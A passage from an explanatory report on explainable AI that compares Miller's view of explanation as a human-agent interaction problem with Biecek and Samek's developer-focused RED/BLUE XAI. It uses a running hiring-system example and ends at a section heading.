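# Who explanations of AI models are for, and whether understanding them is a human-agent interaction problem

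## What it means to explain a model, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make a model's outputs or workings understandable to people. Banks use models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the model, can say why it gave a particular answer. XAI researchers have devised many techniques for explaining these answers, but they disagree about what makes an explanation good. Much of the disagreement is about who should be able to understand it.

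### What a trained model is

A model in this sense is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case and returns a number or a label. In older, rule-based software, a programmer wrote out every step from input to output. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators of a machine learning model specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions. Usually they give it examples with the right answers attached. The algorithm compares the model's answer with the right one, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. Developers choose the examples, the general shape of the function and the measure of error, but the algorithm sets the final parameters.

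Sometimes a person can read the parameters anyway. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale of 0 to 20. Her first model is a straight line:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

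The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade for a pupil with that grade, and each further point in Portuguese adds about three quarters of a point to the prediction. Then she fits a small neural network to everything the dataset records about the pupils. Each of its three layers multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The average squared error on pupils outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But a high weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect on it, depending on all the other weights.

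Researchers can print every weight in a model, but Beisbart and Räz explain that so many units interact in such complex ways that scientists cannot easily match their activity to features a person would recognise in the data. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a single unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. People call such models black boxes, though the line between these and readable models is blurry. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, point out that linear models and decision trees also become hard to analyse as variables multiply, and they say the difficulty starts with as few as ten parameters.

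### A hiring system and the people around it

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hiring system, which we will also use throughout. The system ranks applicants using data such as résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. An applicant named April ranks tenth, and the company rejects her.

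April asks why. The manager, who may have to answer for decisions based on the ranking, asks how the system uses applicants' data to judge who is worth hiring. The developer, who wants to improve the system, asks where it goes wrong and which part of the code and parameters is responsible. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for answering the others.

XAI papers often group April and the manager as "end users" because both encounter the model's output without having helped develop it. But the manager is an operator, someone who works with the output, while April is an affected person, someone others make a decision about. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides the roles further. In its loan example, the lender's counter staff operate the system, senior employees set the policy for acting on its scores, and the applicant is the "decision-subject".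 This report calls both groups of staff operators. Operators and affected people can want opposite things from the same explanation. The applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the system well enough will game it.

The same person sometimes has more than one role, as with a driver who follows a route-planning app. The roles are also not always clear. Tomsett and colleagues report debating among themselves whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision when a system recommends a treatment.

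### The main kinds of explanation

Most of the methods below are post-hoc, meaning researchers apply them after training to a model that was not designed to be readable. The sample outputs about April are invented.

*Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to an output. One widely used method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the average applicant scores 50 and April scores 46. The model would give her 56 with only her test results filled in, and 44 with only her employment record. Adding the test results raises the score by 6 if they come first and by 2 if they come second (from 44 to 46), so their share is the average, +4. Adding the employment record lowers the score by 6 if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its share is −8. The explanation April sees is "test results +4, employment record −8", which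 adds up to −4, the difference between her score and the average. Another method, LIME, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near that single case. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reviews LIME as a way to explain predictions while treating the model as a black box.

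A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With two more years of experience, April would have come fourth." It gives her a goal but reveals little about how the model weighs anything else. Several such statements can be true of the same application, so somebody has to choose one.

*Concept-based explanation* describes a model's behavior using ideas that people already use instead of raw inputs. Researchers might collect applications that show leadership, look for a pattern of activity they share inside the model, and measure how the ranking changes with that pattern. The manager would then read "Leadership experience: strong positive influence on rank." Other researchers build models that must first identify named concepts and then use them to produce an answer.

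Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the components and computations inside a network that produce its outputs. They might find, for example, that a group of units becomes active when a résumé has a gap between jobs, and that switching those units off moves April from tenth to sixth. A developer can use that finding, but April probably cannot.

Finally, if the ranking comes from a language model, the model can give *written reasoning* with its answer, such as "April has good test results but less management experience than the nine candidates above her." This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the text is itself an output of the model and may not match the computation that put her tenth.

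Explanations can be compared by their faithfulness and comprehensibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Comprehensibility is how well a given explainee, the person who receives the explanation, can follow and use it. A model's written reasoning tends to be easy to follow, but its faithfulness is hard to check. A full list of the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but almost nobody can use it.

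### The explanation, the model and the world

When someone says that an explanation produced understanding, they could mean understanding of the explanation itself, the model, or the part of the world that the model describes.

April may understand the explanation "−8" and still misunderstand the model. She may see that her employment record lowered her score by more than her test results raised it. Even that is an achievement, since Speith and colleagues note that laypeople may not recognise what a correlation matrix or a saliency map (an image that highlights influential regions) represents. But if she concluded that a record like hers lowers any applicant's score by eight points, she would be wrong. Her record took off 6 points in one order and 10 in the other, and 8 is an average that matches neither.

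A person can also gain some grasp of a model's behaviour without an explanation. Speith and colleagues describe a consultant who has enough experience with such systems to predict that April will rank well at a particular company. The consultant's grasp is limited, though, and might fail on an unusual résumé.

People also differ in how much of the model they need to understand. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) distinguishes understanding a decision from understanding the model that produced it. April's question is about one decision, while the manager's is about the model.

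Suppose the developer fully explains the model and finds that it marks down applicants with gaps in employment because it was trained on the decisions of past managers, who turned such applicants away. The developer now understands the model but has learned nothing about whether people with gaps do the job any worse. A manager who has watched employees for twenty years may know a great deal about that and have no idea what the ranking system does.

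Researchers easily confuse claims about a model with claims about the world. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) warns that interpretation methods primarily explain the trained model, and show the world only through its "narrow, often distorting lens". Freiesleben and colleagues complain that work in the field mixes up auditing a model with drawing conclusions about the phenomenon. They think researchers can do the second if they choose a suitable method and treat the model as a whole instead of reading meaning into single weights. Even then, without further assumptions, the result is only an association. A company that found a real link between gaps and poor performance would still not know whether the gaps were the cause.

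Philosophers disagree about whether one must understand a model to learn about the world from it. Emily Sullivan has argued that the obstacle is weak evidence connecting the model to its subject, rather than ignorance of how it works. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that current ignorance of how deep networks work does limit what scientists can understand with them. In the hiring case, if a survey finds that applicants consider their explanations clear, the company has learned something about the explanations, but it still needs other evidence on whether the applicants understand the model or whether the model picks good employees.

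### From expert systems to DARPA

AI researchers already faced the question of who explanations are for in the 1970s, when a Stanford team built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred hand-written rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the team, describes how MYCIN's explanations began. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help with debugging. At weekly meetings, the team saw that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. So they wrote a translator, which turned the debugging tool into an explanation for end users. They then added the commands WHY and HOW, which let users move up and down the chain of reasoning. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked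 as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The chapter lists five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

Researchers knew that the same trace of rules did not suit every user equally well. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, built a prototype that asked users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got an explanation with two causal steps, or four if they asked for more detail. A deeper problem, which Swartout (1981) observed in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, was that programs translating their code into English could describe what they did but usually could not justify it as reasonable.

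Still, a developer and a physician could both start from the same trace of the rules, which accurately recorded the program's steps. A trained neural network has no such readable record, so someone has to construct the explanation and decide whom it is for.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made that decision explicitly. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the four years of research from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the target user as "an end user who depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" of an AI system. Its two examples are an intelligence analyst who must decide which flagged activity to investigate, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system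 on future missions. Both are operators, and the call's description of its target user doesn't include anyone in April's position.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) said a user should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. He expected eight to twelve teams, each pairing machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction, and one more team to work on the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan covered users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on a task and their trust. Gunning labelled finding and correcting the system's errors, which was Shortliffe's original purpose in displaying a rule, "Extra Credit".

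### The three positions

Researchers still disagree about how to judge an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls explainable AI "a human-agent interaction problem", and on this view an explanation has to work for the person who receives it. Biecek and Samek would rather researchers designed explanations for developers, who can use them to question a model and fix its faults. A third view, found in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), is that designers must identify the stakeholder before choosing what to explain, so the criteria for a good explanation depend on its audience and purpose.

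## The view that explanation is a human-agent interaction problem

Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that "more AI" would not be enough to solve explainable AI, so he calls it a human-agent interaction problem. He defines human-agent interaction as the overlap of artificial intelligence, social science and human-computer interaction, so a team made up only of machine-learning researchers lacks two of the three kinds of expertise that explainable AI needs.

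He argues that explaining always involves a recipient, and that people explain things to each other in regular patterns that social scientists have studied for decades. He also argues that AI researchers who rely on their own sense of a good explanation will often produce explanations that lay people cannot use.

### Someone explains something to someone

Miller begins with the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that the verb "explain" involves three things, since someone explains something to someone. Miller therefore divides explanation into two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. The product is the resulting explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee until the explainee knows enough to understand the causes.

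Miller thinks most XAI research stops at identifying causes, which psychologists call causal attribution. Suppose a developer extracts every factor behind April's tenth-place ranking and shows her the list. On Miller's account, the developer has attributed causes, but April still has to turn them into an explanation herself.

The second step requires that findings about people talking to people also apply to people dealing with machines. Miller supports this by pointing out that people describe machines in human terms. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the volunteers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue that people will therefore expect a machine to explain itself in the terms they use for human behaviour. That is plausible, but it is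 the weakest part of the argument, because people can see intentions in a triangle without expecting it to follow the rules of conversation.

### The inmates and the asylum

The third step comes from an earlier paper, *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). It borrows an image from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg suspected that XAI researchers were doing the same and checked the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had compiled the list from suggestions by researchers in the field, and none of the three authors had contributed to it.

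The list had 23 papers. The authors set one aside because it was a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. Of those 17, eleven cited no experimentally tested research on how people explain, four cited some, and one described a method derived from such research. The authors could not find the relevant reference for the last. Fourteen of the 17 presented something one could test on people, and four reported such a test.

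Miller and colleagues call the survey "merely illustrative", and a single reading list can't show much about a whole field. Their appendix also shows that the four papers that tested on people are all among the eleven that cited no social science. One of the four is an early paper on LIME, and Miller and colleagues praise its researchers for using a series of experiments to work out how people in their setting judge explanations. So researchers can correct their intuitions without reading any psychology, provided they run the experiments. Miller and colleagues reply that many researchers can't do that, and that for them the existing research is a sound place to start. They also don't ask for human experiments in every paper, since early work can use cheaper substitutes.

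### Four findings about how people explain

Miller draws four findings from the literature that he thinks most AI researchers did not know.

The first is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the *fact*) and Q is what the person expected or had in mind instead (the *foil*). Suppose Mr Jones opened a window. "Because he was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. When April asks why she came tenth, she may mean "rather than in the top five", or "when Ben, who has the same degree, came third".

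A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a different input. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. If a gap between jobs helped put April tenth, and Ben's record has no such gap, then the gap can explain why she came tenth and he did not. This rule can make explaining much easier, since the explainer doesn't have to find all the causes of P. But people often leave the foil unsaid, so the system must ask for it, guess it, or assume that the person is comparing the outcome with the normal case.

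Not every philosopher agrees that there is always a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber accept three kinds of contrastive question: why a thing has one property rather than another, why two things differ, and why one thing has changed over time. They add a fourth kind of question with no foil, the plain-fact question, which people ask out of curiosity about how something fits into the world. The answer has to give an unbroken chain of causes.

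Miller's second finding is that people explain an event by selecting one or two of its causes. Hilton diagrammed a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and counted more than 20 events and 30 causes. Psychologists can partly predict which causes people will name. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave readers two versions of that story and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". More readers wished away the victim's route home when it was unusual, and his early departure when he had left work early. People also prefer to cite deliberate actions over natural events. They explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the air, though the explosion needed both.

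Which cause an explanation cites also depends on who is asking and why. In the talk *Explainable AI*, Miller (2020) quoted the philosopher N. R. Hanson on how different people explain the same road death. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a defective brake and the civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning, and all four can be right.

The third finding is that causes explain better than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. She wants to know what she did wrong. People do not even reliably prefer the likelier explanation. Miller's talk has a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. The doctor puts the chance that she has stopped exercising at 80%, glandular fever at 50%, a stomach virus at 50% and pregnancy at 15%. If the first three are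 independent, the chance of all three together is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

which is higher than the 0.15 for pregnancy. Yet in experiments with cases like this, people favour the single cause. Tania Lombrozo found that the preference weakened but survived when she told participants how common each disease was.

A system that gives people the explanations they like will sometimes give them false ones. Miller is more willing to accept this than many readers would be. He writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is for the explainee to trust the system or to act in some positive way. He notes that the explainer and the explainee then have different goals. An employer who wants April to accept her rejection quietly is in that position, and research on what convinces people cannot determine what the employer ought to tell her.

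The fourth finding is that explanations are social. Speakers try to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which are to say what they believe, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and be clear. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They cited the circumstances of the fight if they thought the partner already knew about George's character, and his character if they thought the partner already knew about the circumstances.

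Listeners rely on the same rules, so extra information can mislead them. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect vanished in a follow-up where participants learned that the facts had been selected at random. Apparently the earlier participants had assumed that the facts must matter because someone had chosen to share them. A chart with scores for forty features could mislead April in the same way, by obscuring the two that decided her rank.

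### Why a spider rather than a beetle?

Miller illustrates the findings with an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists, using these features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the system labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. "Spider" is the fact and "beetle" is the foil. The contrast rules out one of the five features, the stinger, because neither animal has one. The other four all differ, but the system selects only the legs, answering that the animal in the picture has eight and beetles have six. If the user had asked why an image showed a fly rather than a beetle, the contrast alone would have left a single feature, since in this table flies and beetles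 differ only in their number of eyes.

The user then asks how the system knows that the animal has eight legs, and the system highlights the legs it counted in the picture. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system replies that it only classifies arthropods. The four questions are about, in turn, the classification, the leg counting, the training and the purpose of the system.

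Miller argues that to answer all of these questions, a system needs a second model of its own decision-making, used only for explaining, and a record of what it has already told the user. He says the dialogue is not meant to be realistic. A real image network may have no entry for "number of legs" to look up. He also acknowledges that the second model may only approximate the first, in which case its answers could be clear and relevant but wrong about the network.

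### Does the claim reach developers?

Miller limits himself to what he calls everyday explanations, which explain particular facts, such as one decision. He covers scientific explanation, which deals with general relationships, only where it bears on these. He does so because users lose trust in a system when they cannot understand the decisions they observe, and they are not trying to construct general theories. That describes April well, but less so the developer of the hiring system, who wants to know where the ranking goes wrong across thousands of applicants.

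Some of the findings carry over to developers, who also ask contrastive questions, such as why the new version ranked April in tenth place when the old one ranked her fourth. But giving only selected causes is risky when a developer is looking for an unknown fault. If the system marks down everyone who has a gap between jobs, the penalty is normal behaviour, and an explainer that favours abnormal causes may leave it out. Van Bouwel and Weber's plain-fact question, which is answered with an unbroken chain of causes, seems closer to what the developer needs.

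Cooper's complaint is also much weaker here, because Biecek and Samek start from developers' needs, and programmers who design for themselves have the right audience in mind if the audience is programmers. Miller could accept much of this, since he lists debugging among the uses of explanation and says his findings will not suit every application. A developer is still a person who has to make sense of what she sees on the screen. But the detail in Miller's account comes mostly from studies of people explaining single events to each other, and she can learn little from it about how to study a whole model.

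### Turning conversation into a protocol

If explanation is a conversation, engineers need to know which moves can follow which. To find out, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, labelled the moves in 398 explanation dialogues and derived a set of rules. The dialogues came from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court hearings. Typically, a question opens the dialogue, and the explainer answers it or asks for clarification. The explainee can then accept the answer, ask for more, or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the explanation can resume when the argument ends.

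They tested the rules with a computer version of the board game Ticket to Ride, in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's eye movements and earlier moves, and the player could question it in a chat window. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route to Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh and got a further explanation. The player then objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed. Fourteen players produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 followed the rules. The other five broke them because parts of the dialogue overlapped, as when a player began an argument before an earlier exchange had finished.

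The result of 96 out of 101 is less impressive than it sounds, because a hidden person wrote all the agent's messages to fit the protocol and ended any dialogue in which the player made an illegal move. Following the protocol also doesn't show that the player understood the explanation. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton included an examination stage, in which the explainer asks new questions to check the explainee's understanding. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts and count the explainee's acknowledgement instead, but April could say "I see" without having understood anything.

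Their transcripts are also evidence on whether people treat machines as they treat each other. People argued about explanations when talking to other people, except in the Reddit sessions, but hardly ever when talking to chatbots. The game players did argue with what they believed was a machine, so the chatbots may not have been good enough to argue with.

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, ask whether the machine can also understand the person. They start from Donald Michie's proposal in the 1980s that the best learning systems would teach people what they had learned. Michie considered only messages from the machine to the human. In their model, each party makes predictions, explains them, and can learn from the other's replies. A reply ratifies, refutes, revises or rejects what the other party sent,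 unless it ends the session. An explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. Applying these three conditions in each direction gives six axioms. Intelligibility is one-way if the conditions hold in one direction and two-way if they hold in both.

Refuting an explanation can be a sign of understanding it, as their example shows. A system classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid, and the first reason it gave was a low probability of air-space opacification, meaning cloudy patches in the lung. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation left out an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist judged that the explanation missed the main thing, but had to understand it to make that objection.

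The axioms are easy to satisfy, though. A hiring manager who clicks "agree" on every ranking has ratified every explanation, and Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that ratifying or refuting does not always show understanding. They also assume that the two parties in their model share a test for whether two explanations agree. Such a test exists for explanations in formal logic, but somebody would have to build one for explanations in ordinary language.

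### Do people understand more when they can ask?

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested understanding directly. They recruited 200 people online and trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. Participants first guessed the answers for ten people without help. Then they studied ten other cases with the model's predictions and explanations, each followed by a practice question. Finally, they saw the first ten people again and said what the model would predict. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other could get them only by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed.

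The groups started out equal, but by the end those who had asked questions predicted the model significantly better (p = 0.004). They did not feel they understood it better, and they were no more confident. This supports Miller's view that people benefit from steering the explanations they receive. It also shows that how well people feel they understand is a poor measure of their actual understanding.

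The participants were not good judges of what helped them, either. The highest scorers made particular use of questions about what would happen if one attribute changed, yet high and low scorers alike rated the answers the least useful. These questions may have helped, or more diligent people may have been the ones who asked them. Either way, Miller's warning about researchers' intuitions seems to apply to users' intuitions too.

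Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the experiment's 200 participants, after excluding people who rushed, dropped out or failed attention checks. One check removed people who justified their final answers by a meaningless attribute, and excluding people that late could itself skew the comparison. The "dialogue" was a menu of preset questions that didn't allow free conversation or adapt to the person asking. Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In one, interactive explanation improved understanding but took longer and left users less satisfied.

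Chatbots built on language models can now hold the open conversations that Madumal and colleagues needed a hidden person to conduct. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that researchers should therefore stop treating conversation as just a way to deliver an explanation, because timing, tone, memory of earlier exchanges and the chance to repair a misunderstanding help make an explanation work. Its evidence is three scenarios adapted from earlier research. In one, a 72-year-old woman named Margaret asks her health app what worried it. The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averages 142/91, and that her medication adherence score is 61%. The reply is accurate, but it confuses her, and she does not mention it at her next medical appointment.

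Another of their scenarios shows the opposite danger. A travel assistant tells a user named David that it chose family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant constructed the reason afterwards. The explanation is excellent as conversation because it is short, relevant and fitted to what he said. None of Miller's four findings would help him discover whether it was invented, and Mathur and Desai warn that such fluency may lead people to trust a system too much.

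### When a doctor wants a justification

Miller says the social process of explanation usually aims to give the explainee enough information to understand an event's causes. *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors who consult a diagnostic system typically want something else. In its example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, fever and a dry cough. The system suggests a form of haemolytic anaemia, a disease that destroys red blood cells. The doctor asks why it isn't acute leukaemia, which would explain the same symptoms. The system answers that leukaemia would not account for two of the blood findings.

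The doctor's question has a fact and a foil, as Miller would expect, but on this view she asks it to find out whether the diagnosis is right. Someone who understands why a diagnosis holds can also say what would follow in similar cases, for instance if the patient were a man or had other symptoms. An engineer building the system would want that ability because the system has to work for many patients, but the doctor is treating only this one. Understanding helps her only so far as it helps her reach the right diagnosis, and Bodlović and colleagues concede that it sometimes does. They argue from how such a consultation would naturally go and did not observe doctors, so "typically" is their judgement.

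Miller draws the same distinction when he says that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. He also discusses research showing that much of what people say when they explain is support for a claim, and the protocol he helped design allows for argument. The objection therefore doesn't affect most of his position. A doctor who challenges a diagnosis is still interacting with a machine, and designers still need to know what she is asking for. But the objection does undermine the use of transferred understanding as the general measure of success. April's hiring manager may be in the doctor's position and mainly want to know whether the ranking is sound.

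### Evidence for and against

Miller's later work moves in this direction. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI". Usually, a system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". An evaluative system instead gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the user proposes, and need not recommend anything. A hiring manager who thinks April deserves an interview would see which parts of her application support that view and which count against it, and could then do the same for another candidate.

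Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system around a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, it compares how probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis) ]

In a made-up example, an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other skin lesions. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about +1.1, so an irregular border is evidence for melanoma. A regular border appears in 40% of melanomas and 80% of other lesions, which gives about −0.7, so it is evidence against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this measure to concepts found in photographs of skin lesions and shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

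Le and colleagues ran experiments comparing this approach with a system that made recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who saw evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups and relied less on the machine. They were slightly more prone than the recommendation group to under-reliance, or disregarding the machine's help when it would have been right. One would expect this drawback from a system that leaves the decision to the user.

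Evaluative AI also takes more effort, and people may prefer a simple recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* therefore recommends evaluative AI for expert work with serious consequences, such as medicine and law, where there is time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale, and a company with thousands of applicants might well say its hiring is such a case. The proposal also does little for April, because the decision was never hers. It also covers only decision support. Miller says explainable AI has other uses, such as verifying systems and making scientific discoveries, and he does not suggest that evaluative AI should replace it there.

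## The view that explanations should first serve developers

In a 2024 paper subtitled "Explain to question not to justify", Biecek and Samek argue that XAI researchers should put far more effort into methods that help developers find and repair faults in models. For example, a hiring model might mark down applicants with gaps between jobs. Even if the hiring manager uses the evaluative system that Miller proposes to look through the evidence for and against interviewing April, the model will keep marking down April and everyone else with such gaps.

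They think people now expect too much of XAI, hoping for models that everyone can trust and understand and that also outperform humans. They also think researchers' pursuit of incompatible goals under one name slows everyone down, so they divide the field in two.

### RED and BLUE

RED XAI stands for "research, explore, debug" and serves developers. BLUE XAI serves lay users and takes its letters, rather less neatly, from responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst and Ethics. Biecek and Samek compare the two in a table:

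| | RED XAI (model validation) | BLUE XAI (human values) |
|---|---|---|
| Why people produce explanations | To research data, explore models and debug models | For responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions and ethical issues |
| When people read and use them | Mostly during training, to empower the developer | Mostly during inference (when the finished model is in use), to empower the user |
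| Direct audience | Power users, model developers, AI researchers | Lay users, customers, patients |
| What makes an explanation good | It is faithful to the model and data, and actionable | It is simple and easy to understand |

They describe these as typical perspectives and say that many applications involve both. They illustrate the RED side with an engineer who wants the model to work in all or almost all cases, and the BLUE side with a citizen who asks where a decision they received came from.

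The bottom row is best read as showing what each audience will give up. A developer will accept complexity to get a faithful explanation, but April often can't. She still needs the explanation to be faithful, because a simple but false account of her rejection is no use to her, and she would also like one she can act on.

Biecek and Samek modelled the split on Leo Breiman's 2001 article "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Breiman saw a growing gap between statisticians who wanted to understand data and those who wanted algorithms that predict well, and he urged the first group to take up practical problems they were overlooking. Biecek and Samek likewise want researchers to take up the overlooked problems of RED XAI. They also borrow Breiman's idea of a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but work differently. (The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which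 witnesses give different accounts of one murder.) If two ranking models are equally accurate but only one penalises gaps between jobs, a developer who compares them can choose the one that doesn't.

The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find weaknesses that need fixing and a blue team defends it. The comparison suits RED XAI, since the developer is trying to break her own model. It suits BLUE XAI less well, because explaining to April why she was rejected may defend the company's decision but doesn't defend the model.

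Biecek and Samek discuss eleven reviews of the field, mostly recent and highly cited, as evidence that researchers neglect RED XAI. Six concentrate on trust, users' rights and similar themes, three on how to evaluate explanations, and only two on finding faults in models. Eleven reviews are a small sample, and reviews show what researchers write about more than what they build. Biecek and Samek also suggest that companies may keep their best debugging methods secret, for security or to stay ahead of competitors, in which case there is more RED XAI than the public literature shows.

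### Five fallacies

Biecek and Samek blame part of the confusion on five beliefs that they call fallacies. One is that every model is either interpretable or a black box. They object that large linear models are hard to read, and that the word "transparent" leads people to assume that a model is correct and free of bias. The second objection is a good one, because a scoring rule that openly deducts five points for any gap between jobs is easy to read and may still be unfair. But differences in how readable models are can matter a great deal, since a developer would find the penalty in that rule much faster than in a neural network.

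Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can hide the fact that a model doesn't work, and that developers should examine every kind of model. This reply doesn't address her advice to use interpretable models, which is also a decision for developers.

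Biecek and Samek also reject the search for a single best method. Researchers often list desirable properties and then present a method that has them, but SHAP, LIME and other methods measure slightly different things. Experience with mechanistic interpretability supports this. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his Google DeepMind team's work with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into patterns that people can try to name. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting a concept the team already had in mind. When developers use many methods, someone has to combine them. Biecek and Samek compare this task to that of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, and they say exploring a model will always take skill and imagination.

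The third fallacy is that there is a "true explanation" for a method to match. In medical imaging, for example, an expert may outline the tumour in a scan, and researchers then score an explanation by how well it overlaps with the outline. Biecek and Samek answer that for some problems nobody can draw such an outline, that several explanations may be equally valid, and that a mismatch may come from a flaw in the model rather than in the explanation. The last reason is the strongest. If a model recognises tumour scans by a hospital stamp in the corner, a faithful method will highlight the stamp and score zero, even though the stamp is what the developer needs to know about. But the example also shows that there is a truth about the model, which is that it uses the stamp. Biecek and Samek need there to be such a truth, since they want RED explanations to be faithful.

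### Is a user study the ultimate test?

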